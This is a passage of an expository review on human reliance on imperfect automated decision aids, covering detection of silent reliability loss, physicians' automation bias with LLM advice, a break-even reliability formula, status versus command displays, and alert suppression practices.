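Most people in these experiments knew their aid could make mistakes, and its error rate was usually fixed. But if a sensor deteriorates during use, the operator first has to notice that the aid's advice has become less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far reliability must fall before people report it.

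Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an aid. In each scenario, the aid was initially either 75 or 90 percent reliable, and participants learned its reliability over at least 60 training trials. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without notice. Participants checked the individual outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become worse. Tan and colleagues then calculated how far reliability would have to fall for there to be a 50 percent chance that a participant would report it.

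| Trials since training | Loss needed, aid 75% reliable at first | Loss needed, aid 90% reliable at first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The figures for 20 trials are extrapolations, because the largest loss in the experiment was 10 points. According to the fitted curves, a typical participant has only about a 14 percent chance of reporting a 10-point loss within 20 trials and about an even chance within 40, so an operator could act on a lot of bad advice in that time.

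By the end, participants seemed more sensitive to losses in the aid that started out worse, but they were also more willing to report a failure in it when nothing had changed. Based on the same curves, the chance of a false report within 100 trials was about 31 percent for the aid that started at 75 percent and 9 percent for the one that started at 90. A person watching for degradation has an alert threshold, just as an aid does. The better aid's record seems to have raised that threshold, so participants took longer to report small losses in it but made fewer false reports.

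Chance also makes small drops in reliability hard to detect. An aid that falls from 90 to 85 percent reliability makes about 15 errors in 100 trials instead of 10. Even at a constant 90 percent, the number of errors typically varies by about three in either direction, so an observer who noticed every error still could not be sure that reliability had fallen.

Operators at work have a harder task than these participants, who knew that reliability might fall and checked the aid's outputs against the screens. An operator who relies on an aid's silence won't see most of its misses, and if faults are as rare as the worn bearings, there are few misses to see.

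### Professionals with faulty AI advice

Recent medical trials have tested whether professional knowledge protects people from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources.

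Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Physicians could choose whether to use the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent did. Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

Physicians with unchanged advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with the faulty advice scored 73.3, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The faulty advice also reduced the share of correct first-choice diagnoses from 90.5 to 76.1 percent. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not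 show whether physicians would have done better with no advice.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in the advice for three of six cases. Physicians who also saw cues about the advice's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

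Long experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of cancer suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent.

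The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI product was simulated. The experimenters had also built up trust by first giving ten correct suggestions in a row. A real aid whose sensor fails after months of good service may have built up much more trust.

People may also accept advice they doubt. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The study suggests that people may accept advice because it is plausible, saves effort or is hard to check independently. Designers therefore cannot assume that operators who report low trust in advice will reject it.

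### When operators ignore good advice

Operators also make the opposite mistake of ignoring correct advice, often with the same aids. The busy drone pilots whose aid often gave false alarms missed more than half of the failures, although the aid had alerted them to nearly all of the failures. In hospitals, where staff may see many unneeded alerts, this problem is called alert fatigue.

Some professionals also rely little on an aid that mostly gives good advice. The nurse study contrasts its results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified images. The dermatologists relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice, but relied mostly on their own judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the AI.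 Some lost much of their trust after seeing it make an error, even when its overall performance was within the expected range.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that operators can fail to use much of the good advice available to them. In this trial, fifty US physicians diagnosed written cases, half with GPT-4 and their usual resources and half with the usual resources alone. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

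In the study by Goh and colleagues, physicians who could consult GPT-4 gained little from it, even though the model did better than they did when it worked alone. Part of this difference may come from how the physicians questioned the model, since the researchers wrote the prompts when it worked alone. The study also did not measure how often physicians saw a correct suggestion and rejected it. Still, withholding the model's wrong answers would prevent few errors among users like these, because they made little use of its answers, right or wrong.

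## How unreliable an aid must be before silence is better

An operator who stops receiving an aid's advice avoids its wrong answers but also loses its right ones. Whether silence is better depends on how often the aid is right, how well the operator does alone, and how much right and wrong advice each change the operator's decisions.

### The break-even formula

Suppose a ship's officer has to identify what kind of vessel is approaching, and an aid suggests an answer. Let h be the officer's accuracy alone, a the accuracy after correct advice and b the accuracy after wrong advice. If the aid is right in a share r of cases, the officer's accuracy with the aid is

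r × a + (1 − r) × b

Advice helps if this is higher than h, which means that

r > (h − b) / (a − b)

The right-hand side is the break-even reliability. Its numerator is the accuracy lost to wrong advice, and its denominator is that loss plus the accuracy gained from right advice.

If h is 0.80, a is 0.95 and b is 0.45, right advice raises the officer's accuracy by 15 points and wrong advice lowers it by 35. The aid must therefore be right 70 percent of the time (0.35 / 0.50) to break even. An aid that was right 90 percent of the time would raise the officer's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent, while one that was right 60 percent of the time would lower it to 75 percent.

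| Situation | Alone (h) | After right advice (a) | After wrong advice (b) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Clear weather, heavier reliance | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Fog, a and b unchanged | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Fog, advice harder to check | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Fog, all three lower by 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

An officer who relies more heavily on the aid catches fewer of its errors, so the aid has to be more reliable to be better than silence. If fog's only effect is to make the officer perform worse alone, the aid can be less reliable and still be better than silence. Even an aid that is usually wrong can help in that case.

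The third row is probably too favourable to the aid, though. Fog that hides the other vessel also hides what the officer would use to check the advice, so a and b are likely to fall as well. The break-even point stays the same if all three fall by the same amount, but it can rise above its clear-weather level if b falls furthest. The fog may also obscure the camera's view and lower r. A designer who knows only that the operator is struggling therefore cannot tell whether advice has become more or less worth giving.

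If an officer always follows the aid, a is 1 and b is 0, so the break-even point is h, and the aid has to be more accurate than the officer to help. The break-even point is also h for an officer who follows the aid half the time at random, because the gain and the loss both halve. It drops below the officer's own accuracy only if the officer accepts right advice more readily than wrong advice.

The formula can account for the consequences of decisions by weighting the gain and the loss. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) describes a team that earns one unit for each correct decision and receives a fixed penalty for each wrong one. Increasing the penalty raises the stakes but doesn't move the break-even point, because the more accurate option still scores higher.

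The break-even point changes when the mistakes that advice causes are more or less serious than those it prevents. In the clear-weather case, if each mistake the advice causes is three times as serious as each one it prevents, the loss counts as 1.05 instead of 0.35 and the break-even point rises to about 88 percent. If the prevented mistakes are three times as serious, it falls to 44 percent. An aid that prevents collisions but causes some needless detours could be worth having at quite a low reliability.

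### The 70 percent estimate

The best-known estimate of a break-even point comes from a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. *Separation Management*, a 2012 technical note by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes their method. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons between unaided people and users of an imperfect aid from 16 studies. A comparison scored 1 if the aided group did significantly better, −1 if it did significantly worse and 0 if neither. A few scored 2 or −2 because a study that tested several levels of reliability found a further significant step up or down in performance. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero, the break-even point, at a reliability of 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

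This scoring ignores the size of each effect, and whether a difference is significant depends partly on the size of the study. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with effect sizes, measured in standard deviations. They dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly because those studies lacked a usable comparison with unaided people, and added three others. Their line crossed zero at 65 percent reliability, but the 95 percent interval ran from 39 to 72 percent. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

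The evidence of harm is also thin. All nine negative effects in the second analysis came from two studies by the same research group that used similar tasks. One was the joystick experiment by Dixon and colleagues, in which the aids were 60 percent reliable. Without those two studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate.

Both analyses included only studies in which people could see all the raw data and knew, from training or instructions, that the aid made mistakes. An operator whose only source is a drifting sensor meets neither condition. If the operator has no other information, h may be little better than a guess, so a poor aid may still be better than silence. But an operator who has not noticed that a good aid has become unreliable will probably follow more of its errors than these participants did, which would raise the break-even point.

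An aid's measured reliability also depends on whether its correct silences count. The FAA wanted to know whether its conflict probe, which predicts when aircraft will come too close, was good enough to show on radar controllers' screens. Rein and colleagues found that the probe's reliability was above the whole interval for the crossing point if they counted the many pairs of aircraft it correctly left unflagged, and below the whole interval if they didn't. The pump aid's 99 percent reliability likewise came mostly from correct silences.

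Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, put the break-even point at around 75 percent reliability and note that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below it, even though they would do better to ignore it. They may not know how unreliable the aid is, since even people who are looking for a decline can take dozens of trials to notice one.

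Operators may also have other work to do. In Schuler (2024), *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, participants used an aid to look for threats in images while doing a tracking task. They accepted some loss of accuracy in finding threats so that they could give more attention to tracking. For such operators, the formula has to cover both tasks. An aid that makes them slightly worse at finding threats may still be worth keeping if it frees enough attention, and if a designer silences it, they have to go back to studying every image themselves.

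### Why other tasks give other thresholds

In *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, Xu, Ma and colleagues found a much lower threshold when people identified types of vehicle. An aid that was 90 percent reliable made them faster and reduced their workload. A 70 percent reliable aid still helped, and a 50 percent reliable one hindered them slightly, though not significantly. Xu and colleagues estimated that an aid would have no effect at about 55 percent reliability. But the aids changed people's speed, not their overall accuracy, so this figure measures something different from the officer's break-even point.

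Harder tasks also seem to lower the threshold, as the formula predicts when h falls. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006), an aid that was only 60 percent reliable improved people's performance on a very difficult search for military targets in a drone simulator. The effect sizes that Rein and colleagues collected vary widely even at similar levels of reliability. Aids that were right 64 percent of the time lowered drone operators' performance by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations, while an aid that was right 67 percent of the time improved performance on an artificial visual search by about three standard deviations.

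Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 judgments from ten data sets, on subjects such as skin lesions, deepfakes and hotel reviews. They compared people with and without AI advice, separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. Their figures imply that right advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 5.3, so advice would help on average if the AI were right more than about 49 percent of the time. The AI was right in 77 percent of cases, and its advice raised accuracy overall by about three points.

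The same calculation for the simulated flights in Skitka's NASA report gives a threshold of about 80 percent. The aid raised students' accuracy by about 13 points on events it handled correctly, but lowered it by about 51 points on the others. The loss was so large partly because the aid failed on easy events, which unaided students nearly always got right. The formula with a single h does not account for this, because it assumes that the operator alone does equally well whether the aid is right or wrong.

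These two figures are extrapolations, because people would probably respond differently to an aid that was right only 49 or 80 percent of the time. In a meta-analysis, Schuler found that people check an aid more, and follow it unchecked less often, as its alerts and silences become less trustworthy. The extrapolations are more realistic for a sudden fault that nobody has noticed, since the operator will keep treating the aid as before.

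The kind of error matters too, and which kind is worse can depend on the task. The two faulty aids in the joystick experiment by Dixon and colleagues were equally reliable, but students acted on 35 percent of the false alarms from one and overlooked only 5 percent of the failures that the other missed. Wickens and Colcombe, however, found an advantage for more false alarms when student pilots watched for air traffic conflicts while steering, with an alert that was 75 percent reliable. The pilots detected conflicts and steered better when the alert made four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each.

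An aid may also tell operators little that they don't already know. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a choice between two equally likely answers, in which the operator and the aid each hold a set of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the aid's clues that the operator already has. If a set of clues has a total strength of τ, whoever holds it is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion. An operator who adds the aid's evidence to their own, as if none of it were repeated, is right with probability Φ(s), where

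s = (τ_operator + τ_aid) / √(2 × (τ_operator + τ_aid + 2λ × τ_aid))

The last term under the root is the penalty for counting the same clues twice. An operator who is right 80 percent of the time alone, and who uses an aid that is right 70 percent of the time, will be right about 84 percent of the time if the two share no clues. If the operator already has all of the aid's clues, accuracy is about 79 percent, slightly worse than with no aid.

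*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a general rule for operators who double-count in this way. Any aid helps if the overlap is below one half. Above that, the aid must reach a minimum capability to help, and this minimum rises with the overlap. We know less about how strongly real people double-count, because the overlap in Kong and colleagues' data was too small to measure this well. But the overlap is clearly large when an aid and an operator read the same level sensor.

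Two aids with the same reliability can also differ in how well they signal their own errors. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people made judgments before and after seeing an AI's answer, and were right about 55 percent of the time on their own. With four AIs that were each right 66 percent of the time, people's accuracy ranged from 67 to 78 percent, and was higher when the AI's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. People also reached 78 percent with a fifth AI that was right only 55 percent of the time.

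So a designer cannot apply a cut-off of 70 percent, or any other figure, from one task to another. The designer has to measure the quantities in the formula with people doing the actual job, both when the aid is right and when it is wrong, under the conditions in which it is likely to fail.

### How little people gain from a good aid

People often gain much less from a reliable aid than they could. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured this shortfall in three experiments with 113 people. Participants saw images of blue and orange dots and had to say which colour was more common. The task was hard because each dot had only a 52 percent chance of being the dominant colour. In some blocks of trials, an aid gave its answer first, and participants knew it was right 93 percent of the time.

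Participants working alone were right about 84 percent of the time, a sensitivity (d′) of about 2. The aid had a d′ of 3, which corresponds to being right about 93 percent of the time. If two independent judges weight their evidence ideally, their joint sensitivity is the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities, here √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. Participants who combined their judgment with the aid's in this way would have been right about 96 percent of the time. They reached only about 90 percent with the aid, so they would have done better by always copying its answer. Across the three experiments, the aid raised d′ by 0.54 and left it 1.00 short of the ideal, so participants got about a third of the possible improvement.

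Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with several simple strategies. Participants did better than they would have by tossing a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid. Their sensitivity was closest to what they would have achieved by deferring to the aid in a random 93 percent of cases, although their individual answers did not fit that pattern. More plausibly, they moved their threshold toward the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. In two of the experiments the aid also rated the strength of its evidence, and participants seem to have ignored the ratings. In *Beyond Accuracy*, by contrast, the quality of the AI's confidence made a large difference.

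People fall further short of the ideal use of an aid when the aid is more reliable. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60, 85 and 96 percent reliable. Only the 85 and 96 percent aids improved performance, but people fell far short of the ideal use of both. They came close to it with the 60 percent aid, because the ideal was to give that aid little weight. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) found the same pattern with 127 people, who were furthest from the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, both of which make advice more valuable.

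The same problem appears in tasks other than judging coloured dots. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people made very inefficient use of an aid. Kong and colleagues analysed 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models. The help raised accuracy by 21 points, although people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Those helped by GPT-4o, the stronger model, still did worse than the model alone. In the data Berger and colleagues analysed, people whose first judgment conflicted with correct AI advice adopted the advice in only 34 percent of cases.

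This under-use suggests another option besides advice and silence, using the aid's answer without showing it to the operator. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The procedure was about 4.5 points more accurate than giving people the advice.

The procedure beat ordinary advice by 10.4 points when the AI was right but did 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong, so its advantage would disappear if the AI were right in fewer than about 53 percent of cases. It also needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the data set, and a crew in an emergency may have nobody to spare.

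## Dropping the recommendation but keeping the information

A designer who doubts an aid's advice can remove its recommendations and leave everything else on the screen. This turns a command display into a status display. Operators lose some help when the aid is right, but they may make fewer mistakes when it is wrong.

### Pilots in icing conditions

The best-known test of this trade-off is a flight simulator experiment that Sarter and Schroeder published in 2001. Ice on an aircraft's wing can make the wing stall, or lose lift. Ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, can make that stall instead, which causes the nose to drop. The two stalls require nearly opposite responses. A pilot normally recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps.

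Pilots may not know where the ice is. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the research programme behind the experiment. The programme surveyed regional airline pilots, and 93 percent of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but the tailplane is often out of sight. The programme was also developing an aid that would infer ice from changes in how the aircraft flew. Such an aid could be wrong even with working sensors, because in simulations, sinking air in a long atmospheric wave reduced an aircraft's performance much as ice does.

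Sarter and Schroeder randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking icing can cause. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had none. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that recommended a response. According to Manzey and colleagues, the command display also showed the icing condition, so its users had the same information plus a recommendation. The aids were right 70 percent of the time.

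Bragg and colleagues report how often the pilots stalled, with the two displays taken together:

| Aid's output | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

If success means avoiding a stall, the break-even formula gives (0.70 − 0.11) / (0.82 − 0.11), so the aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time to leave pilots no worse off. If it were right 70 percent of the time, pilots would stall on about 39 of 100 approaches, compared with 30 for pilots with no aid. The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that unaided pilots would have stalled equally often on the approaches where the aid was right and those where it was wrong.

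Wrong information hurt pilots' performance with either display, but it did more harm with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Manzey and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to pilots who followed the aid even though the shaking they could feel contradicted it. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. With only nine pilots in each group, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size. Sarter and McGuirl later tested another remedy, a display of the aid's confidence in its own output.

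Accurate information about ice can help pilots even without an explicit command. *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection* describes a NASA simulator test in which 29 pilots flew approaches with a simulated icing problem. Pilots given live cues about the aircraft's reduced limits, along with alerting messages, had fewer hazardous upsets than those with ordinary displays. The test compared only these two groups, so it does not show whether commands would have worked better or worse.

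### When a ranking works as a recommendation

Crocoll and Coury had found a similar difference in 1990, in a simulated air-defence task where participants identified and engaged targets with an imperfect aid. The aid gave either status information about a target or a recommendation on how to identify it, and its errors harmed performance more when it gave a recommendation. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) reviews this experiment and a more detailed one by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007).

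Rovira and colleagues compared four aids in a simulated battlefield task. Participants studied a map, picked out the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. One aid listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them. Another ranked all the pairings, a third showed the top three and the last showed only the top one. The aids were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

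When the aids were right, participants made more accurate decisions. The gain was smallest with the plain list and grew as the aid narrowed the choice. The aids that ranked or selected pairings also made decisions faster. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three aids that ranked or selected, but not with the plain list. The loss was larger with aids that were right 80 percent of the time than with those right 60 percent of the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute this to over-reliance, since people who rarely see an aid make a mistake have less reason to check it.

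An aid can therefore mislead people without giving an instruction, since putting the options in order was enough to produce the loss. If a designer deletes the words "open drain valve" but leaves that response at the top of a menu, the aid may mislead operators almost as much as before.

A plain list probably also protects people better when the fault is in the ranking than when it is in the underlying data. If the ranking is wrong but the distances behind it are right, a person who sees only the distances has no error to follow. But if a faulty sensor put an enemy unit in the wrong place, the plain list would contain the error too, just as the drifted tank level stays on the screen after the instruction is removed.

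### More automation, better routine work and worse failures

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They defined an aid as more automated if it does more of the work within one of the four stages or takes over a later stage. A system that recommends a treatment is thus more automated than one that only diagnoses the patient.

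For each experiment, they ranked the aids twice, by degree of automation and by the results people achieved with them, treating results as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the results always rise with the degree of automation, −1 if they always fall and 0 if there is no relation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
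|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the aid broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine work but worsen performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues compare this to felling trees, because taller trees fall farther. The results for workload and situation awareness (how well people knew what was going on) were weaker and less consistent. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

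Six of the experiments compared aids that only gathered or analysed information with aids that also helped choose an action. The average tau in these six was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the critical boundary lies between informing and choosing. They advised designers to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions if a return to manual control is a serious concern.

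The −0.90 rests on very little evidence, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from the same Berlin group, and one was the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues. In that experiment, the loss appeared between recommending actions and carrying them out, rather than between informing and choosing. Once the aids were gone, students who had received only a diagnosis and students who had also received recommended actions both kept the oxygen level in range better than they had before they got an aid. Only students whose aid had carried out the actions for them did slightly worse than before.

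A breakdown is also a different problem from wrong advice. After a breakdown, operators know they have to do the task themselves, but they may be out of practice or may not know the state of the system. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice under situation awareness, where the overall relation was weak. For a designer worried about a sensor that misleads the operator, the icing and battlefield experiments are more relevant than the figure of −0.90.

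### Why a status display might protect operators

A pilot who reads "ice on the tailplane" still has to work out what to do, and may recall that tailplane icing tends to shake the control column and notice that the airframe is shaking instead. If the message is "nose up, retract flaps", the pilot can obey without thinking about the tailplane, and would have to reason backward from the response to the kind of ice that calls for it to notice the mismatch.

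A related explanation from Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo is that an aid that lists options without rating them leaves people to weigh the options themselves, so the aid's errors affect their judgment less. People who receive a recommendation may stop looking for alternatives. Onnasch and colleagues point to the generation effect, the finding that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. An operator who regularly chooses the actions may therefore understand the plant better when the aid fails.

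These explanations fit the pilots who ignored the shaking. They also fit the battlefield results, since the plain list was the only aid that left all the weighing to the participants. They fit the life-support experiment less well. The wrong diagnosis misled six of the 14 students who received only a diagnosis, seven of the 14 who also received recommended actions, and five of the 14 whose aid would also carry out the actions. Dropping the recommendation would have prevented at most one student from being misled, and groups this small could easily differ by that much by chance.

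One possible reason is that the diagnosis worked almost as a command, because the students ordered repairs from a menu and the choice of repair followed from the diagnosis they accepted. But each location of ice on the icing status display also called for a particular recovery, and that display did reduce the harm. Pilots could feel the contrary evidence without looking for it, whereas the students had to open each reading with a mouse click. Even so, most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed, so a lack of checking cannot be the whole explanation.

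Other experiments also show that people can follow a wrong statement the way they follow a wrong instruction. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutoring decisions made by tutors and by paid participants recruited online through Prolific. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than people who saw none. When the AI gave a label without an explanation, tutors got 66 percent of these questions wrong and Prolific participants got 76 percent wrong.

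Extra information about how an AI reached its answer doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) notes that several kinds, such as maps of the parts of an image that influenced the model, have often helped in individual studies. But their effects on reliance and performance have been mixed across studies and settings.

Information can also mislead by directing attention. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a system by Lindvall and colleagues that guides pathologists to regions of an image that may contain a tumour. It does not show whether the model classified a region as tumour, or how confidently, so the pathologist has to judge each one. Lindvall and colleagues set the threshold to catch as many tumours as possible, so a pathologist who found nothing in the marked regions could be fairly sure that the rest of the image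 was clear. Pathologists can reject false alarms because they examine every marked region, but if the system deteriorated and left a tumour unmarked, they might never look there.

### The cost in time

An operator who receives information instead of an instruction still has to decide what to do, and in an emergency there may be no time for that. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, therefore suggest that command displays may be better when a pilot has to respond at once, for example to a stall, even if some of the commands are wrong. They prefer status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. A stall close to the ground, one of the cases that matter most, is urgent and the wrong response could be fatal, so this advice does not settle which display to use.

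The choice can be written in the same form as the break-even formula, with separate values of a and b for each type of display. The command display gives better results if

r > (b_status − b_command) / [(a_command − a_status) + (b_status − b_command)]

The numerator is the accuracy that the status display saves when the aid is wrong. The first term of the denominator is the accuracy that the command display adds when the aid is right. The numbers in this table are invented to show how time pressure can reverse the choice:

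| Situation | Status display: aid right / wrong | Command display: aid right / wrong | Command is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several minutes to decide | 0.90 / 0.55 | 0.95 / 0.35 | 80% |
| A few seconds to decide | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.95 / 0.25 | 50% |

If the aid is right 70 percent of the time and the pilot has several minutes to respond, the pilot would be right in about 80 percent of cases with the status display and 77 percent with the command display. With a few seconds, the figures would be 66 and 74 percent, because the pilot has less time to catch a wrong command and less time to turn correct information into an action. The formula compares only the two displays, and a pilot might still do better with neither.

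How much time a recommendation saves varies between experiments. Rovira and colleagues found that recommendations made battlefield decisions faster. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students given only a diagnosis took an average of 28.3 seconds to order the correct repair, and those also given recommended actions took 28.5. Both groups identified nearly every fault correctly while their aid was reliable, compared with about 91 percent for students with no aid. The diagnosis alone provided almost all the benefit, so designers could have dropped the recommendations with little loss of performance. Only the aid that also carried out the actions was faster, at 20.9 seconds.

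Pilots flying by hand have much less time than this. A flight director displays bars in the cockpit that show the pilot how to pitch and bank, so the pilot does not have to work out each correction from the other instruments. This saves effort when the bars are right, but a pilot can also closely follow bars that are wrong. Investigators considered this danger after the loss of Air France 447.

Designers can reduce the extra time pilots need by giving them the information before they need it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 32 professional pilots who had to choose an alternative airport after a problem in flight. One version of the system recommended up to three airports once the emergency had begun. Another recommended nothing but marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. A third version gave these hints in normal flight and added recommendations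 in the emergency, and a baseline version had no AI.

The continuous hints helped pilots consider things the system did not cover, and pilots accepted them better than recommendations alone. In their comments, pilots asked more for ways to gather information quickly than for an answer. But the hints sped up decisions only when combined with recommendations. A designer who removes the recommendations when a sensor becomes doubtful would lose that speed just as the emergency begins, although the pilots would already know something about the airports around them.

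## Alert suppression in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals

A designer who removes an aid's recommendations but keeps its information still has to decide how to handle alerts. In an emergency, alerts can arrive faster than anyone can read them, and many add nothing to what the operator already knows. Suppression means withholding an alert from the operator, either by a rule built into the system or on someone's command.

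An alert may be suppressed because the operator doesn't need it or because it is thought to be false, and the risks differ. When workers drain a cooling-water tank to clean it, the low-level alarm is correct, but the operator already knows why the level is low, so the alarm can safely be hidden until the cleaning ends. When the tank is in normal use, a sensor that has drifted can set off the high-level alarm falsely. Hiding that alarm is riskier, because if the level really is high, the tank will overflow without warning.

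### Unneeded alerts and false alerts

The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), an advisory circular for designers of airliner cockpits, defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A nuisance alert is inappropriate or unnecessary, but the system is working as designed. Both definitions depend on what caused the alert, not on whether it is true. Even with a good sensor, the pump aid gives many alerts when no bearing is worn, and the FAA's definitions would make these nuisance alerts. The term "nuisance alert" can therefore cover both true alerts that nobody needs and alerts that are wrong.

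Most suppression rules deal with true alerts that nobody needs. *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (NUREG/CR-6691), an NRC report from 2000, lists nine approaches to processing alarms, the control-room term for alerts. Three generate extra alarms, for example when an expected event fails to happen. The other six hide alarms and rely on the sensor readings being correct. One hides alarms that are normal during startup, and another hides minor alarms during a major event. Checking whether a sensor has failed is a separate, earlier step.

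Suppressing alarms can make things worse if a faulty signal goes undetected. One common rule shows the alarm for the cause of a problem and hides the alarms for its consequences, so operators see "pump trip" but not "low flow". If a faulty contact signals that a running pump has stopped, and a blockage then cuts the flow, this rule would hide the real low-flow alarm and show only the false pump alarm.

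### Five ways to hold back an alert

The main ways to suppress an alert differ in who decides to suppress it and how it returns. The entries for shelving and removal from service describe usual practice under ISA-18.2, a standard for alarm systems in process plants.

| Method | Who decides | What stays on record | How the alert returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition by flight phase | The designer in advance, or the crew for an unusual operation | Design documents and safety tests, plus a cockpit indication if the crew set the inhibit | When the phase ends or the crew cancels the inhibit, if the condition persists |
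| Suppression by plant state | The designer, in advance | A list of hidden alarms that operators can open | When the plant's state changes, or on request |
| Time delay | The designer, in advance | Often nothing, if the reading recovers in time | When the reading has stayed past its limit for the whole delay |
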